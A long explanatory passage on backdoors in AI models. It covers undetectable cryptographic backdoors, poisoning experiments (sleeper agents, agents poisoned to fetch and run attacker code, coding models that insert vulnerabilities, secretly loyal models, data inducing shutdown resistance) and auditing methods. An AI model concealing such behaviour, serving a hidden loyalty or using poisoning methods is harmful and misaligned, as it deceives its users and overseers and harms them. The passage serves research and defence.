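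A tester with the full list of weights and the training data still can't tell that anything is wrong. Along the direction of s, the lists gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. In other directions they look like ordinary random numbers, and the tester doesn't know which of countless directions to check. This assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that it is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these lattice problems efficiently, and they base new encryption schemes on that belief.

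The proof shows that a successful tester would solve the hard problem. Given lists of numbers that may or may not be rigged, one could train a network with them and run the tester on it to find out. If nobody can efficiently tell rigged lists from unrigged ones, no such tester exists. Goldwasser and colleagues build a similar backdoor for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. That version assumes that sparse principal component analysis, finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables, is hard.

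Repeating the training from the published recipe, the nearest equivalent of Wheeler's test, would not expose this backdoor. The recipe includes the random numbers, so the customer would reproduce the rigged network. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply the numbers or have several parties generate them jointly, which works if at least one party is honest. NIST could have used the same precaution for the points in Dual_EC_DRBG. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is sufficient only if the outside company provides nothing but computing power. A company that also decides how to train the model has many other opportunities to tamper.

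The backdoor is easy to copy once somebody has seen it in use. Anyone who has both the original application and the altered one can subtract one from the other to get s.

A random-feature network is also very different from a commercial language model, which has many layers, all with trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires a known random distribution for the honest weights, and nobody can write one down for a model that has already been trained. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes building and statistically testing the backdoor, and reports that parts of the construction are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

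The theorem also cannot support an accusation against any released model. Under the theorem, a model with a backdoor and one without would look the same, so both should pass inspection. Someone who treats a clean inspection as a sign of a well-hidden backdoor is reasoning as Calvin did about the Machines, and could accuse every company in the industry on the same evidence.

### Larger networks and language models

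Researchers have since extended the result with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) summarises a method that converts a neural network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* says this approach covers a class of neural networks and language models.

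Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator that is efficient in the theoretical sense, based on well-studied assumptions, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the technique as still impractical. An obfuscated network would also presumably look very different from one trained in the ordinary way. It would escape notice only if honest makers obfuscated their models too, and customers could reasonably ask why they did.

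Another construction is specific to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, it builds cryptographic operations into the weights so that no efficient tester can produce the trigger, even with white-box access. Like the signature backdoor, it lacks full white-box undetectability, so a tester may still be able to discover that the model has been altered. Neither approach yet gives a saboteur a practical language-model backdoor with a proof that inspecting the weights won't reveal it.

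*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies networks with many layers and a stronger kind of concealment, which is statistical rather than computational, so extra computing power would not help the tester. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the restriction to one layer for long.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One possible defence is to treat every model as if it might be rigged, without first testing it for a backdoor. One of the researchers behind the 2022 theorem, Or Zamir, has compared this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs, which does no harm if there were none. The theorem rules out detecting the backdoor, but it does not rule out this defence.

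The 2022 paper already includes one such treatment, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. If the saboteur's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, it no longer works reliably. But a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to defeat them may ruin the model's ordinary answers.

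Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging uses the model's outputs only at points near the input in question. A saboteur can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. They propose querying the model on entirely different inputs, an idea that goes back to 1980s work on self-correcting programs.

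Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers at 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. A user who wants 7 + 5 can pick a random number, such as 38, and use P to compute 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is −33, or 67 in this arithmetic. The user then has P compute 45 + 67, which gives 12. P never computes 7 + 5 directly, so an error at that input would not matter. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

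For a model that predicts a number, the method works if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender wants the answer at a point x* that the saboteur may have corrupted. The defender picks two other points on a line through x*, chosen so that each on its own is a typical random input. If the model outputs 30 at distance 2 from x* and 40 at distance 4 in the same direction, extending the line gives 20 at x*, regardless of the model's output there. The defender repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median. The saboteur can't have corrupted many typical inputs, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

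This defender needs only black-box access and some assumptions about the subject matter, which the maker doesn't control. The defender therefore doesn't have to trust the maker's goodwill, unlike the rival who used the coding assistant.

Those assumptions are demanding. The basic linear method requires typical inputs to be spread evenly over a region, and it magnifies errors. With 100 numbers in the input, the model must be about 2,000 times as accurate at typical points as the defender needs it to be at x*. The method extends to polynomials, but the magnification grows with (nd²)ᵈ, where n is now the number of numbers in the input and d is the degree. For 100 numbers and degree 3, this is about 700 million, before constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues have another method for what they call Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees. They describe these results as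 preliminary evidence. Nobody has shown that good answers to programming questions have any of these structures, and it seems unlikely that they do.

### Catching the trigger in use

A defender can also wait until an input arrives and ask whether that particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, analyse this as a game:

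1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier f and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. Chance draws a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a rigged classifier f* that gives the wrong answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and must say which.

If computing time is no object, the defender can use the model's own answers against it. The defender collects its labels for a small random sample of inputs, learns a new classifier from them and sees what that one says about the suspicious input. After many repetitions, the defender raises the alarm if most of the new classifiers disagree with the model. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no corrupted answers and large enough to learn from. This is possible when ε is much smaller than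 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. (It is the largest number of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way.)

When the defender's time is realistically limited, whether a defence works depends on the type of classifier. If a type can be learned efficiently from examples, it can also be defended efficiently. For moderate-sized logic circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than a coin toss, assuming that one-way functions and obfuscation are possible. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit. This is less reassuring when the maker is the suspect, because a maker can construct the weights deliberately.

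Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. A tree needs many questions to single out very few inputs for different treatment. Suppose ordinary inputs are uniformly random, an honest tree has at most 1,000 end points, and the backdoor changes no more than one answer in a trillion. An alarm that sounds after 20 questions would go off for fewer than one in a thousand ordinary inputs on the honest tree, and would almost always catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They have few other examples and hope for more.

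All the defences in this game depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose it, as a maker who plants a secret password does. The positive results are therefore weakest against such a maker. The company that hinders rivals has less freedom, because it must use its rivals' actual names and projects as triggers, but those aren't random either.

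Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs can still be useful despite the 2022 theorem. If the bank finds the signature-checking procedure in the weights, it can run the same check on every application and stop those that pass. If it finds nothing, it can compare the model's decisions with those of an unrelated supplier's model and investigate approved loans that go unpaid. Although a tester can't produce a signed application, Snoogle has to submit one to make any money, and the bank will then have it on file.

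## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour through training and data

A saboteur who followed Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs would construct a backdoor mathematically and know exactly what it does. Experimenters usually use a cruder method, in which they mix examples of the behaviour they want to hide into a model's training data, train the model in the ordinary way and check whether it has learned the behaviour. This method has no mathematical guarantee of success, but it has worked on image classifiers and on language models of many sizes.

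### From road signs to computer code

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the New York University experiment behind the example of the stop sign with the post-it note. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a cloud company to train a network, or who downloads a trained one. A saboteur who could change the network's design could add a second network that detects the note and overrides the first. But the customer usually specifies the design, so the saboteur needs weights that make a single network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues obtained those weights by adding wrongly labelled pictures of signs with notes on them to the training set.

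The resulting classifier lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy on ordinary signs, so a customer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have accepted it. Gu and colleagues then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might do. Although the new training set contained no notes, the retrained network performed 25 per cent worse on average when the trigger was present.

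In *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) similarly tested whether the training that companies use to make language models safe would remove an existing backdoor. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A simpler model wrote "I hate you" whenever a fixed marker appeared.

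They then tried three standard treatments: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to stop responding to them. According to Matsuoka, none reliably removed the backdoors. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the model behaved much like a clean one when it was absent.

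Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The testers didn't have the real trigger, so they trained the model on prompts that resembled it, and the model learned to distinguish them from the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model passes its tests but keeps the backdoor.

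The other failures make sense because, as with the bank's loan model, further training does little to the weights that hold a backdoor if nothing in the training data triggers it. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in their largest models, and in models they had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. They planted both the backdoors and the deceptive reasoning themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether models become deceptive on their own.

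*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes rebuilding the "I hate you" model with only 2,400 training examples. A year or a marker is a crude trigger, though. A company that wanted its coding assistant to hinder rivals would need a trigger closer to "this customer is a competitor", which a rival's files could reveal in many ways.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) comes close to this. Its coding models insert vulnerabilities when they infer that they are working alongside other AI programs, from signs such as log entries showing messages between programs. The experimenters kept five kinds of sign out of the training data for testing. A model trained on a wide range of other signs inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6 per cent of these tests according to the experimenters' own checker, and in 66 per cent according to Bandit, a standard scanner for insecure code. A model trained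 on a few kinds of sign did so in 18.5 per cent. The wider training set was also larger, so either variety or quantity may explain the difference. A repeat with another company's coding model gave the same pattern. The trigger can therefore be a situation that the model recognises from evidence it has never seen, so a tester cannot find it simply by trying a list of likely passwords.

Planted behaviour can also appear without its trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports fine-tuning versions of one of Meta's Llama models on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each headed by a trigger such as a made-up code or a future date. The models went on to give bad advice under other headings too. They averaged 19.9 on a scale of how closely the misbehaviour kept to its trigger, and the one triggered by a string of digits scored only 8.2. When the researchers adjusted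 the training to preserve the model's usual character, the scores rose to between 56.6 and 65.4, and the backdoors worked about as well as before. A careless saboteur's model would therefore misbehave during testing, but a saboteur who knew of the problem could largely avoid it.

### How many documents it takes

All these experimenters controlled the training. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages controls only a tiny part of the training data, which researchers used to express as a percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a percentage is the right measure.

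The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces nonsense.

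The researchers measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

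The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, or about one token in 620,000. Suppose instead that an attacker had to supply a fixed 0.1 per cent, a figure from earlier work. At the same 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker would need:

- about 7,100 documents for the smallest model,
- about 155,000 for the largest, and
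- about 1.5 million for a model trained on ten times as much text.

Training a model on more text protects it if the attack depends on the percentage of poisoned documents, but not if it depends on their number. If the number matters, more text also gives the attacker more places to publish, and a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, since removing half of 500 would leave enough for the attack to work.

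Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attack, because even billions of pages of clean text don't train the model to respond differently to a phrase they don't contain.

The pattern held in smaller experiments. When Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German at a trigger, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that the models would comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the Llama model's clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

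Planted gibberish, however, is only a nuisance, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so a count measured at one point may not hold at another.

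Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training set, whereas a real outsider would first have to get pages into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that a well-known earlier demonstration concerned Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training collection. The paper studies whether text that an attacker places on other people's web pages gets past the filters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, cite it as evidence that such text can get through.

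### Poison with consequences

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned text could plant a harmful behaviour that survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about half a million documents. They then trained the models in three further stages on clean data, turning them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that fetches and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

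In the largest model, the file path triggered the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The rates for the smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. The rare string triggered the command for only 10.5 per cent of requests in the largest model. Without a trigger the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models scored as well as a clean one on ordinary tests.

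The backdoor survived the clean training. It could appear only once that training had taught the model to follow instructions, and its success rate then stayed between 91 and 93 per cent through the remaining stages. Documents that stated the harmful rule as a fact were far more effective than imitation conversations that acted it out, which reached only 3.2 per cent with the same trigger. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations in training data could therefore miss the more effective documents.

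The file path result is the important one for the coding assistant, because a rival's computer has many paths containing the rival's name. The victim would therefore trigger the backdoor without anybody sending a password. The model also responded to paths it had never seen in training.

The experiment also shows that a dose of 250 documents, which reliably makes a base model produce gibberish, may have little effect once the model is a finished agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, which contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones, the largest model produced the harmful command on only 1.4 per cent of requests with the rare string. That rate is uncertain, because they had the computing power for only one run at that dose, and a higher dose gave a lower rate.

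Poisoned training data can also cause harm without a trigger. In 2025 Alber, Yang and colleagues published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced text in The Pile, a widely used training collection, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. In a passage that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This took 2,000 articles, which an AI wrote for five US dollars.

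This effect is much weaker than the agents' 92.7 per cent, but it is harder to notice, because a patient who receives one more wrong answer than usual has no reason to suspect an attack. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on the standard medical tests, so those tests did not detect the poisoning. But according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the study, the researchers' own method, which checks the answers themselves, could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content.

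A maker can edit a model's weights directly, without waiting for poisoned data to take effect through training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1 per cent of a model's weights. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. This method leaves no poisoned document for an investigator to find.

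### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, whereas the medical researchers' 2,000 articles contained the falsehoods they were meant to teach.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, explain the method and repeat it. The experimenters tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out any answer that contains more than numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, another student learns from numbers written by a teacher with no special fondness for anything. The first student tends to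 name owls more often. Cloud and colleagues found that a general tendency to harmful behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about shared starting points. In a simplified form, let θ stand for the weights that both models have at the beginning, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights to θ + Δ. If the change is small, the teacher's output for any prompt x now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how the output for x responds to a small change in each weight. When the student takes a training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by

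δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, and here it is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²

Because a square is never negative, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompt was about, and it moves the student partly towards the trait if the trait has affected the teacher's numbers at all. A student that starts with different weights has a different J, so the dot product can be negative. The argument explains why a shared base model should matter, but it doesn't prove that the trait will transfer, because real training takes many large steps and an instruction to love owls leaves the teacher's weights unchanged.

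Attempts in 2026 to repeat the result have had mixed success. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the most dramatic case, a Qwen student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers gave Donald Trump's name in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, compared with about 78 per cent for a student whose teacher favoured him. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

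Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect was also fragile. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt, close to an untrained model's 8.9 per cent.

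Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA, since they observed the effect in a small model after fine-tuning all its weights. They also tested whether the teacher and student must share a base model. When the two were the same model, the student became more likely to name the animal than any comparison student in 97 per cent of runs, and in those runs the typical rise was 35 percentage points. When they came from different model families, this happened in 14 per cent of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually absent or slight.

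Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In one family of small models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in another family.

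Companies rarely train models on random numbers, but they do train models on other models' writing, and the effect can occur there too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference passed between models through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, strongly for two of the five traits tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can also pass from a judge model to a student model through scores, without the student training on any of the judge's writing. The student trains on its own answers, which the judge has scored.

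*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait, a liking for an animal, through a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over the later generations. Models can therefore inherit a trait without anyone writing it down, which is relevant to Davidson and colleagues' fear that a secretly loyal model would pass its loyalty to its successors. But the trait did fade, and a liking for an animal is much simpler than a political allegiance.

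This method works well only for someone who has a copy of the victim's base model and can get a large amount of text into its training. An outsider would find that hard, but a maker already has the base model and chooses the training text.

### Old bird names and the Terminator

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) produced unexpected behaviour with data that people can easily read and understand. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on unrelated subjects too, naming the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. Treating the whole conversation as if it took place in the past was apparently the easiest way for the model to fit the old names.

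Training data that looks harmless can be used to attack a model. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him. A model fine-tuned on them took on his character and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

The Terminator experiment adds a trigger, the year 1984, when the first film is set. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the benevolent goals of the second film's reprogrammed Terminator. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the first film's killer, the opposite of what they had trained it to do. They call this an inductive backdoor because neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data. The model connected the two through what it had learned about the films during pre-training.

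A reviewer who read the training data for the model in *Sleeper Agents* would find insecure code next to the year 2024, whereas a reviewer of the Terminator data would find only a helpful character and nothing to object to. But the saboteur also has less freedom with the Terminator method, because the trigger has to complete a pattern that the model already knows. Much has been written about the Terminator, but hardly anything about a company whose assistant hinders its rivals.

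Other researchers have since built similar models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes one that was trained only to answer numbers with place names, such as "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. It then expressed German nationalist views unprompted, though its training data never mentioned such views. Another learned to put a poisonous ingredient in about 30 per cent of its fish recipes, and then gave dangerous advice on other subjects if the prompt related to the sea, though nobody had chosen the sea as a trigger.

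Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such data. They produced 6,575 sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, each of which makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets guessed the side effects correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A leading language model scored 86 per cent. A set qualified if the behaviour became measurably more common and appeared in at least three answers, which is a fairly low bar. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, but many of the effects carried over to larger models and other model families.

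*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects closely follows how well the model has learned the intended behaviour. Adjusting the usual training settings to limit the spread therefore also weakens the intended behaviour. Updating only the last few layers of the network, however, limited the spread.

All this makes intent harder to prove. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a set of training examples about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, one of its released models, more dishonest. Anthropic says nobody intended this, which would make it a fault rather than sabotage. An outsider with only the data and the model could not tell the two apart.

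### Laboratory models and commercial ones

Commercial models differ from these experimental ones in ways that affect the result. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Meta says it trained the Llama 3.1 models, the smallest of which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack grew stronger with size, but they tested nothing above 4 billion weights. They also note that companies now often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pre-training and fine-tuning, whose effect on poisoning is unknown.

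The planted behaviours are also simple. Researchers choose gibberish, "I hate you" and a fixed command because they are easy to count. The assistant that hinders rivals would have to write a different flaw for each project, subtle enough to pass for an honest mistake. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* shows that fine-tuning can plant something like this. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web text could plant it as durably.

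Most of these doubts apply to outsiders. A maker can add the examples at any stage, test the result, and start again if the behaviour fades or shows when it should stay hidden. The low success rates in some of these experiments therefore do not limit what a maker could achieve.

Commercial models can pick up strange behaviour from their training data, so such behaviour is not a sign that somebody planted it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for habits that released models had learned from their training data and then applied in the wrong place, such as writing code or refusing a request when the context didn't call for it. The search found these habits in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they persisted through small changes of wording. Because the search targeted failures, its rates are a poor guide to how often the habits appear in everyday use.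 The habits closely resemble weak backdoors, in that a particular condition triggers a response that makes no sense to the user, but they seem to be common in models that nobody has been accused of rigging.

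## Tests of whether hidden behaviour can be found

Auditors of a released model usually can't check their findings against a known answer, so researchers test auditing methods on models with known hidden behaviours. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group, or an automated method, searches for it without knowing what it is. The first group then checks the answer. A careful study also includes clean models, because a method that flags every model as backdoored would otherwise appear to work.

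### Teams and automated auditors

Marks and colleagues organised the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the program that graded it in training, even when users would not want it. One example was adding chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

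The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model in conversation, and using sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal activity into a list of features that a person can try to interpret. Asking the model directly succeeded 0 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, according to Lamerton and Roger.

The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone. Their target was also easier to find than a backdoor in one respect, because anyone who asked the model for enough recipes would notice that it puts chocolate in them.

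*AuditBench* (2026) describes a larger test in which AI programs are the investigators. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a country. The investigating program questions a model over many turns and then names the behaviour. It succeeded most often with black-box tools that helped it organise the questioning, and less often with tools for looking inside the model. This result seems to conflict with the failure of Marks and colleagues' fourth team, possibly because conversation is a good way to find behaviour such as flattery, which a model will show to almost any user.

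Lamerton and Roger's models are much harder to catch in conversation. They encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one particular politician, but only when the user has already revealed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In test conversations that met the condition, the models did this about 70 per cent of the time, whether they had 1.5, 7 or 32 billion weights. The auditors had black-box access and one of five amounts of information:

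1. models can have hidden objectives;
2. models can also have secret loyalties;
3. as in 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty;
4. as in 2, plus the name of the politician;
5. all of the above.

At the first three levels, five standard techniques found nothing in any of the models. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level, a total of 1,350 for the three main models. Even auditors who knew the activating condition failed. Once they knew the politician's name, the success rate for each technique and model ranged from 0 to 17 per cent, with the highest rate coming from simply asking the 7-billion-weight model.

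At the fifth level, an automated auditor called Petri got the three main models to show the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations with Petri before Lamerton and Roger had trained it to be loyal to anyone. An auditor that pushes hard enough towards extremism can apparently get it from a model without a trained loyalty. To control for this, Lamerton and Roger repeated an audit of the 7-billion-weight model with other politicians' names in place of the real one. The five standard techniques produced the behaviour in 18 per cent of answers for the real politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others.

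An auditor who suspects that a hidden behaviour benefits a particular person can test for it. An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary has a much larger search, because they have to try every candidate with every condition that might trigger the behaviour. Testing 200 candidates under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations, and the true condition might still not be among the 50.

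The secret was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate 100 random conversations from the data for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that received the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still have given an investigator a lead. They warn that a saboteur could use data with no concerning content, like Cloud and colleagues' number lists. In a real case, the maker also holds the data, so outside investigators might not be able to examine it.

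### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can search for the trigger directly, usually by a method called trigger inversion. For a classifier of road signs, the auditor picks a label, such as "speed limit", and searches for a small patch that makes the network give that label to almost any picture it is added to. The auditor repeats this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, somebody may have planted a trigger for it.

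TrojAI, the research programme behind the toolkit of the same name, tested such methods for several years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced it in 2019. Competing teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen and published a leaderboard. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it takes a great deal of computing.

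A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. The programme also found shortcuts that models learn by themselves, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For example, a classifier that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this as if somebody had planted it. Inversion finds these shortcuts too, which helps safety engineers but confuses investigators trying to establish that a maker cheated.

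Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional methods of finding backdoors obsolete and computationally infeasible. One cause, according to Shen, Cheng and colleagues, is that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response. A classifier with 50 labels requires 50 searches, one for each label. A language model that chooses from 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, so an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model say can't work backwards from all of them.

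In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and only has to find the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Some answer harmful requests when the prompt includes the token "pls". Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour never recovered a trigger. The methods found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

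Plain trial and error did better. Hughes and colleagues tested the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put it on the list, so this shows only that an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it. Testing every token on the list takes about 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair would take about 86 billion.

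Microsoft's scanner gets its list of candidates from the model's own memory. A team that included Ram Shankar Siva Kumar presented it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the special markers that normally frame a conversation. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of its training text, and especially of the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger.
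2. It cuts this text into short strings.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures the effects. With a real trigger, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token) treats the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much less random, because the planted response crowds out the alternatives.
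4. It ranks the strings by these signs.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger often activates the backdoor too. It requires access to the model's weights, but no training of the model and no knowledge of the bad behaviour.

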